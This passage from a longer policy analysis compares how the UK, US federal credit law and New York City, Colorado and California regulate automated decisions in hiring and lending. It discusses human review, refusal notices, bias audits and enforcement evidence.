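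The ICO estimates that reading the guidance costs £111 per organisation. It assumes that a manager, who costs the employer £35 an hour including overheads, reads the 14,184 words at 75 words a minute and finishes in three hours and ten minutes. The ICO calls this a lower bound because several teams in a large firm would have to read the guidance.

To estimate how many firms the guidance affects, the ICO applies the 1% from the government's 2024 data survey to all British businesses and arrives at 44,000. If each firm reads the guidance once, the total one-off cost is about £4.9 million, slightly more than a year of the legal savings. On these figures, total savings exceed the reading cost from the second year. But if the same 44,000 firms share the savings, each gains about £107 a year, enough to pay for only a little of a solicitor's time.

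Savings this small could mean that the old ban was a light burden, or that the estimate leaves out most of the burden. The estimate counts only lawyers' fees. It omits the staff time that firms spent on human review to stay outside the ban, and the services they never launched because of it. In the graduate scheme, the new text saves about 925 hours, or £32,000 at the ICO's hourly rate. Savings of that size at fewer than 150 employers would equal the official figure for the whole economy.

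The £4.7 million figure would be far too low if employers had been obeying the old ban. If most of them were already letting software reject people, the reform saved them little because the ban had cost them little. The ICO's evidence suggests that the second explanation is closer to the truth, at least in recruitment.

### What employers were doing

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) describes this as voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation. Nearly all of it took place before the law changed, so the findings are mainly evidence about how the ban worked.

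Most of the employers believed that the ban did not apply to them, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who advanced to the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that managers often focused on the top candidates. In one case, the tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all of them, but concentrated on the greens, looked at some ambers and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated.

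This seems to conflict with what organisations say about themselves. In a government survey of AI adoption that the ICO cites, 84% said they checked automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. But the survey covers many uses of AI besides decisions about people, and a manager who glances at a red score may sincerely describe that as a check. The official 1% also relies on firms' own descriptions and is probably too low, because firms that call their software "decision support" do not report it as automated decision-making.

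Employers who thought they were outside the rules had seldom put the safeguards in place either. One used a chatbot to interview candidates and decide who would meet a recruiter. The employer told candidates by email that they could ask for human intervention, but it had no method for handling such requests. Two employers offered human review of recruitment decisions as a general way of settling disputes. Only a few employers regularly checked their outcomes for bias.

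The sample is small, and the ICO did not study outcomes, so nobody knows how many good candidates these employers lost. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are likely to be more careful than others. The ICO has told employers to either have a person genuinely review every candidate or apply the Article 22C safeguards.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the error

Either choice depends on a person noticing when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He added that an ineffective reviewer can make matters worse, because the reviewer's presence makes a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposes something close to approval before use,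 in which agencies would have to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval, before adopting a system.

Two more recent experiments concern hiring directly. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs using simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. People who had no AI advice, or neutral advice, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), working for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Despite their professional experience, participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

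People in an experiment don't have to work with the person they choose, and they may be less careful than a real manager. But Hoffman, Kahn and Li's field study of hiring, *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), is not much more encouraging. It covered 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who overruled the test more often hired employees who left sooner. So a high rate of overrides, which a regulator might take as a sign of genuine review, can just mean that managers are replacing the software's mistakes with their own.

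The best evidence for human review comes from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared how staff responded to right and wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account, which gave them grounds for doubting the score.

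A hiring manager with a dashboard of 5,000 red scores has little of that kind. A reviewer who handles a challenge under Article 22C may be better placed, because the candidate can point out a qualification that the software missed. That would be a reason to prefer the safeguards to having a nominal reviewer for every candidate. But none of these studies tested a reviewer who had heard from the person affected, so the most promising version of the British safeguard has the least evidence behind it.

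### The argument over the switch

Civil liberties groups, including Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch, opposed the change while the bill was in Parliament. They object mainly that it moves the burden from the firm to the individual. Under Article 22C, much of the protection depends on a rejected candidate understanding what happened, knowing her rights and having the energy to use them. Public opinion gives the critics some support, since 91% of adults in a government survey were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input.

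The government calls the new rules a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. It argues that firms can use software for more decisions while people keep their rights to an explanation and a review. The government could also use the recruitment study's argument that the old exceptions led employers to collect consent that candidates could not realistically refuse, whereas relying on legitimate interests at least requires employers to consider how the software affects people.

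The study supports the government's view that the ban was not working, since it did very little for candidates with red scores. But it also gives critics good reason to doubt the replacement. Parliament has removed the condition that employers ignored and now relies on the safeguards in Article 22C. The ICO regards these as a clarification of safeguards the old article already required, which employers were also neglecting.

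Much therefore depends on enforcement. The ICO wrote to the employers it thought were making solely automated decisions and set a deadline for them to improve. By the time it published *Next steps*, 16 had agreed to act on its recommendations, though it did not name them. The ICO does not appear to have fined anyone under either version of the British rule. Getting 16 employers to agree within a few months may help current applicants more than a fine that takes as long as the Dutch one against Uber did, but only if the ICO checks that the employers keep their promises.

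Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported that critics accused the ICO of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints, compared its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin", and threatened it with legal action. Weak complaint handling would also harm people under a ban, but it does more damage to a safeguards-based rule. If an employer ignores a candidate's challenge to an automated decision, the regulator is her main recourse short of going to court.

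The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September with the same powers, and it still has no permanent chair (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 26 November the government announced that the barrister Karon Monaghan would review the Commission's culture, accountability and governance (DCMS, *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, 2026).

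### Ten months without final guidance

The ICO had promised to consult on new guidance by the end of 2025. Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* noted in February that the consultation had been delayed. The ICO published the draft on 31 March, almost eight weeks after the law took effect. The consultation closed on 29 May, but the ICO had not published the final version by mid-November. It was also collecting evidence on AI agents until 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

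A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) dates the regulations that require it to 12 May. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) says the code will carry more weight than the guidance, because courts will have to take it into account and the regulator will have to have regard to it in enforcement. In early November, Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) was still telling its readers what to expect from the code. Firms have therefore had to work out what "meaningful" requires themselves or pay a lawyer to tell them. Despite the promised saving on legal advice, they may at first have spent more on it.

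Nobody yet knows whether the switch has increased the use of automated decisions. The official figures are from 2024, before the switch, and even a sharp rise in the next survey could be due to better AI models rather than the new law. A comparison with similar firms in an EU country, where the ban still applies, would help to separate the two effects if the surveys in both countries asked about the same thing.

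There is even less information on whether the safeguards work. The most useful figures would be how many people challenge a decision, how many of them get it reversed, and how often the software was wrong about people who never complained. The draft recruitment guidance advises employers to record challenges, but Article 22C does not require them to publish the numbers. Employers would have to find the unchallenged errors themselves, for example by having someone read a random sample of rejected applications. According to its impact assessment, the ICO will not design its own monitoring until the guidance is final. By then the rule will have been in force for most of a year or longer, and the regulator's only detailed information on practice before the switch will come from about 30 employers who volunteered.

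## Automated credit decisions in the United States

American lenders have worked under a safeguards-based rule for about fifty years, compared with ten months in Britain. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) governs credit bureaus, the companies that compile and sell people's borrowing records, and the lenders that use those records. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA, 1974) at first prohibited discrimination against women. In 1976 Congress extended it to race and other characteristics and gave applicants who were refused credit the right to know why.

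Together the two laws let software make the whole decision, provided that the lender explains refusals and does not discriminate, and that people can dispute the data about them. Neither law's requirements depend on whether a human took part, and applicants have no right to a human review. An American lender therefore gains nothing from the kind of nominal review that kept Uber outside Article 22 for two years.

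### One refusal notice

Suppose the woman whose loan the software refused lives in Ohio and applied for $5,000. The lender buys her report from a credit bureau, uses a points system to score the report and her application together, and refuses her because she scores 170 and the pass mark is 200.

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it denies credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires it to either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. Saying only that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons, because a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant.

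To find the reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average. Acceptable averages under the commentary include those of all applicants and of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The table uses invented figures.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 35 |
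| Card balances | 30 | 52 | 22 | 58 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 50 | 5 | 52 | 7 |
| Time in current job | 55 | 50 | none | 52 | none |
| Total | 170 | 202 | | 237 | |

She lost most on her card balances when compared with people who only just passed, but on missed payments when compared with everybody. The lender may lawfully use either method. With four factors, the choice changes only the order of the reasons, but a lender that scores thirty factors and lists four could send her a different list under each method. The lender also can't leave out a principal reason just because it looks odd, so if the age of the car she wants to buy was one, the letter must include it.

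Because the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the letter to name the bureau, give her credit score and the main factors that lowered it, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days. The factors behind the score may differ from the lender's own reasons, so she may receive two lists. If the report wrongly shows a missed payment, she can dispute it. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify. The lender does not have to reconsider her application afterwards, so she may have to apply again.

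### Reasons from a model without a points table

A machine-learning model often has no fixed number of points for each factor, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 8%, and its model puts an applicant's risk at 4% if she has low card balances and a steady job. High balances alone would raise it to 6%, and a recent job change alone to 5%, but the two together raise it to 15%.

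If the lender adds the balances first, they account for 2 percentage points and the job change for 9. If it adds the job change first, the job change accounts for 1 point and the balances for 10. A common solution, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over the possible orders, which gives 6 points to the balances and 5 to the job change. The letter would then list the balances first. That order is defensible, but she could not tell from the letter that she would have got the loan if either fact had been different.

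In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, said that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In 2023 the bureau added that a lender could not tick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if the real reason was not listed. On this reading, the duty to explain is also a limited prohibition, since a lender may not use a model it cannot explain. But no official tests the explanations before the lender starts using the model, and an applicant cannot tell when a plausible reason is wrong.

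### Errors and disputes

The best measure of how many people need the right to dispute comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit reporting law. For a 2012 report to Congress, its researchers helped 1,001 people check their files at the three national bureaus. About 26% found a potentially important error and disputed it, 21% got a correction, and 13% had their credit score change as a result. For 5%, the change was large enough that they might have got a cheaper car loan. Five percent of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files would be 10 million people.

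About four in five participants who filed a dispute got at least one change, so the safeguard can work. But they had expert help, and most people never check their files. In 2015, the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, and about 70% still believed that at least some of the information was wrong.

The CFPB reported in 2022 that the three national credit bureaus had given relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus blamed companies that file complaints in bulk for paying customers, and these filings may explain part of the fall. But the CFPB also found failures by the bureaus, and in January 2025 it ordered Equifax, one of the three, to pay $15 million for inadequately investigating disputes.

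### Enforcement over lending models

In the best-known complaint about an algorithmic lender, several customers alleged in 2019 that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

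Massachusetts reached a different result with Earnest, a student loan company that settled with the state for $2.5 million. The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One model used the average default rate of the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Another rule automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. Earnest denied breaking the law.

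According to the settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the refusal notices were also unreliable. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes omitted the college's default rate, even though the model used it. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. When Earnest introduced a model to generate the reasons, it sometimes produced none. An employee then had to work out why the software had refused an applicant without being able to see how it had made the decision.

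Human judgement was part of the problem too. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model without written rules for doing so, and some applicants in similar financial positions got different results. The state alleged that Earnest then designed a later model, at least in part, to reproduce the underwriters' decisions.

Earnest stopped using the college default rate in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement, so enforcement did not end the practice, though the settlement bars Earnest from resuming it. The new duties may matter more than the money. Earnest must test its underwriting models for unfair effects every year, name the events that require an extra test, such as a model update, and keep records of each decision for four years. This is a demanding safeguards-based rule for a single firm, and it covers software changes without making the firm wait for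 approval.

### Access and price

Automation probably helped many borrowers whom human underwriters would have refused. In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), Gates, Perry and Zorn compared human underwriters with the software of Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages. Of a set of loans to lower-income borrowers, the underwriters would have accepted about 52% and the software 87%, and the software predicted defaults more accurately. The researchers had ties to Freddie Mac, but if their result is roughly right, a rule requiring human decisions would have caused many false refusals.

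More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, but with less certainty. The CFPB reported in 2019 that the online lender Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower, based on a comparison Upstart did itself.

The gains from machine learning are not evenly spread. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) compared a conventional statistical model with a machine-learning model on American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. The machine-learning model predicted default more accurately, and slightly more people could borrow in a simulated market. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit than white and Asian borrowers, and differences in interest rates grew. Neither model used race as an input. Most of the gap came from the machine-learning model's ability to fit more complicated patterns, and relatively little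 came from its inferring race indirectly. A lender could therefore produce this disparity unintentionally and would find it only by comparing outcomes across groups.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined actual mortgage prices. For many American mortgages, a government-backed company bears the risk of default and charges for it according to a published grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. Default risk should therefore not explain why two borrowers in the same cell pay different rates. Black and Hispanic borrowers nevertheless paid more, costing them over $450 million a year in total. An early version of the paper reported that online lenders discriminated about 40% less than traditional ones, a figure that people still quote. In the published version, online lenders' disparities were about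 the same as traditional lenders' for these conventional mortgages and smaller only for some government-insured loans.

These studies compare technologies or lenders within the United States, so they cannot measure the effect of the American rules. No one has cleanly separated the cost of refusal notices from lenders' other compliance spending. The research does show that lenders adopted automation on a large scale while the law required them to give every applicant they refused individual reasons.

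A comparison with Europe is of limited use because the credit markets differ in other ways. American lenders sell many of their mortgages to government-backed companies, and American credit bureaus record payments made on time, while in France, for instance, the national register covers mainly defaults and over-indebtedness. Either difference could explain a gap in approval rates. European lenders also automate decisions under the contract exception, so they don't provide a comparison group without automation.

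Evidence on discrimination is even harder to compare. American mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, and the last two studies depended on those data. European lenders seldom record ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive, so the lack of similar findings in Europe does not mean that lenders there discriminate less. The comparison is more useful for explanations. American lenders had been giving individual reasons for their decisions for decades when SCHUFA refused to disclose the factors behind a score, so a lender can hardly argue that giving such reasons is impossible.

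### What bank supervisors expect of models

An applicant who sees only her own refusal cannot judge whether a model is sound overall, but bank supervisors can. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked banks to validate their models, monitor them and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to force a change. The guidance mainly addressed losses to the bank and did not cover lenders outside the banking system.

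The supervisors replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of its ideas but is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may start earlier with extra controls. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

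The new guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore applies to a bank's scoring model but not to an AI agent that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a refusal. Supervisors expect the bank to decide for itself which controls are suitable for the agent. They also promised to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned on 9 July.

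### Weaker safeguards under the same statutes

The CFPB has weakened the protections for applicants over the same period, without Congress changing either statute. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists both circulars on refusal notices and another on investigating disputes among them. The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and to reduce enforcement. The American Bankers Association welcomed the withdrawal, arguing that some of the documents were really new rules adopted without the required consultation. The statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, but a lender with an opaque model no longer has to worry about the bureau's strict reading of that duty.

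The bureau went further on 22 April 2026, when it changed Regulation B itself. Since 1977 the regulation had referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not meet as well. The new text states that ECOA contains no such test. A neutral factor now breaches the regulation only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, prints the old and new text.

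Under the old text, a regulator could point to the unequal results of Earnest's use of college default rates and require the company to justify the variable. Under the new text, the regulator would need evidence that Earnest chose the variable in order to treat groups differently. Lenders also have much less federal incentive to test for unequal results, and that testing is how they would discover the pattern that Fuster and colleagues described.

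The bureau calls its interpretation the "best" reading of the statute, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). America's Credit Unions, which supports the rule, argues in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* that the old test created uncertainty and discouraged innovative credit programmes. Lenders can struggle to know which accurate predictors a regulator will later consider unjustified. The bureau could have addressed this by specifying which tests and justifications were sufficient, but it removed the test altogether. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July, eight months after the proposal.

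In a third change, on 1 May, the CFPB dropped pricing and reasons for denial from the data it will require lenders to report on small-business loans, as its *12 CFR Part 1002* explains. This will make it harder for researchers to study those loans as Bartlett and colleagues studied mortgages.

The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the April rule in federal court in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' side. Judges do not have to accept the bureau's reading of ECOA. In the meantime, people can still bring claims over unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, and under some state laws for other credit. Mortgage lenders are asking a court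 to strike down New Jersey's own rule because they say it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A national lender may therefore still have to test its model because of a few states, while an applicant for a personal loan in a state without such a law may have to prove what the lender intended.

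## Audits, notices and opt-outs in New York City, Colorado and California

Federal credit law requires lenders to explain a refusal whether or not they used software to reach it. New York City, Colorado and California have their own safeguards for automated decisions in hiring and several other fields. These safeguards apply only if software played a large enough part in the decision, and the business using the software is the first to judge whether it did.

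### New York City's bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) makes it unlawful to screen candidates for a job or promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law works as a safeguards-based rule, although its wording resembles a ban, because no official approves the tool and the employer may keep using it whatever the audit finds. The law took effect in July 2023.

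New York City's law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by giving a software score a weight of 34%, and work experience and education 33% each. The law covers that tool, but would not if the employer, who alone knows the weights, moved one percentage point from the score to experience.

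The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

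The auditor must also calculate ratios by sex and by combinations of sex and race, and some of these combined groups can be very small. The tool in the city's example selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is reasonable because such ratios are unstable. In this example, though, doing so would remove the only ratio below 0.8.

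For a tool that scores people without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison is not very informative about who gets selected when an employer interviews only the top 5%.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and what the tool assesses. A notice on its careers page is enough. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

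### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each, in October and November 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers could not tell whether any of the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of tool, might give the tool too little weight for the law to apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding an audit it has. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders cannot distinguish these cases. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used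 such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, which is a case of displacement.

Employers have a reason to hide a bad audit, because a rejected applicant could use a low impact ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, even though the ratio itself does not breach Local Law 144. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that the researchers found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the typical audit.

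*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search that found 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This less favourable result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

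The true ratios could be lower still, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.8. If the tool also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would fall to 33% and the ratio to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in that kind of worst case. The share drops to 28% if they spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones. Some audits used no real applicants at all, and at least one used scores from a random number generator.

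Auditors may also pool data from different employers and jobs. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 for each job, but 1.0 when the auditor combines them. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Pooling may help explain this finding.

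### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The local news site Hoodline (2026) reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that time. Other complaints may not have got through. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

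The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so they were already acting as if the law covered them. The comparison shows that the department checked badly, but not how many other employers should have published an audit.

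Timko and Schmidt summarise the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits. The department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. The first point is weak, since an agency that waits for complaints and receives none would see no evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to find out why it received so few complaints. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that it did.

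### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required much more of businesses than New York City's law, which only makes employers publish their ratios. Developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those involved in consequential decisions, would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the Act also required risk management programmes, yearly impact assessments and reports to the attorney general about any discrimination. A landlord who screened tenants with software would have had to look for unfair results before any tenant complained, and act on them.

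The Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged the Act in federal court, and the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler reports. Lawmakers introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

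The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. A business must tell people that it uses automated technology in a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the technology's role and how that person can correct wrong data or ask for a meaningful human review. The law covers any tool that "materially influences" the decision, meaning its output has more than a trivial effect on the outcome. Colorado's law would almost certainly cover the recruiter's score that fell outside New York's law at 33%.

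According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), critics of the old Act objected to its breadth, its burden on Colorado businesses adopting AI and the uncertainty about how to comply. The last objection has some force, because a small landlord cannot tell from the phrase "reasonable care" how much testing is enough. Business groups have similar complaints about the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the state has published no figures on compliance costs and will finish its detailed rules only shortly before they apply. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the promise is not binding. He asks for at least 12 months to comply.

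Consumer groups want stronger rules. The privacy organisation EPIC argued for them to the state in October, together with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. The main harm to weigh on their side is the loss people suffer when a faulty tool denies them a job or a flat, which compliance spending doesn't measure. The 2024 Act would have made businesses pay to look for such faults. Its replacement drops that requirement, although a rejected tenant, who sees only her own refusal, can't easily find them herself.

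### California's shrinking estimate

California estimated the costs of its rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised its regulations on automated decisions in September 2025, in a package that also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. Parts of the package took effect in January 2026, and the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027.

According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's regulations cover businesses that have more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The rules apply when technology makes a significant decision without human involvement, and California's test for human involvement is much like Britain's.

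A business that meets these conditions must give notice before it collects the data, and explain which data affect the output and how it would make the decision for someone who opts out. It must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. People can also ask what output the system produced about them and how the business used it. Employers need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if they use the tool only to assess whether candidates can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

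In its first estimate, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected the whole package to cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and $1 billion a year after that. Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024), writing for business groups, attributed $2.1 billion of the first-year cost to cybersecurity audits and $0.8 billion to notices and opt-outs for automated decisions. In May 2025 the agency proposed a narrower draft that cut back the rules on automated decisions and eased the cybersecurity audits. It projected that the changes would save businesses about $2.25 billion, or 64%, in the first year, the National Law Review reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites the agency's new figure for the automated decision rules as $143 million, less than a fifth of the original, and considers it much too low.

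The agency was now asking businesses to do less, and people lost some protection as a result. The original protections had not become any cheaper. The official estimate of benefits does not show whether the change was worthwhile. The California Department of Finance (2024) put the benefits of the first draft at an average of $18.6 billion a year, far above the costs, but these were mainly losses avoided through fewer cybercrimes, which an opt-out from automated hiring does not prevent.

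Business groups argued that the greatest cost would be slower adoption of the technology. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) started from a 7% rise in the state's output, worth $400 billion a year by 2036, and warned that stifling even a small fraction of adoption would cost tens of billions. To lose $20 billion, California would have to forgo 5% of that gain. This seems unlikely under the final rules, since they apply only to significant decisions and a business can avoid them by having a person properly review each one.

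### Businesses that classify themselves

All three laws let a business decide for itself, at least at first, whether its software is covered. Many employers in the ICO's recruitment study concluded that the British ban did not apply to them because a manager had glanced at the scores, and American employers can make the same mistake about California's test. Colorado's low threshold makes this harder, because a business that wants to avoid the law has to claim that its tool made practically no difference, which is difficult to reconcile with having bought it. Colorado's draft rules also presume material influence in some cases, and the Chamber wants that presumption narrowed.

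Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. This would make a missing yearly update easy to spot. An employer that had never considered itself covered would still be absent from the published records, unless the law also required it to declare which tools it uses and why the law doesn't cover them.

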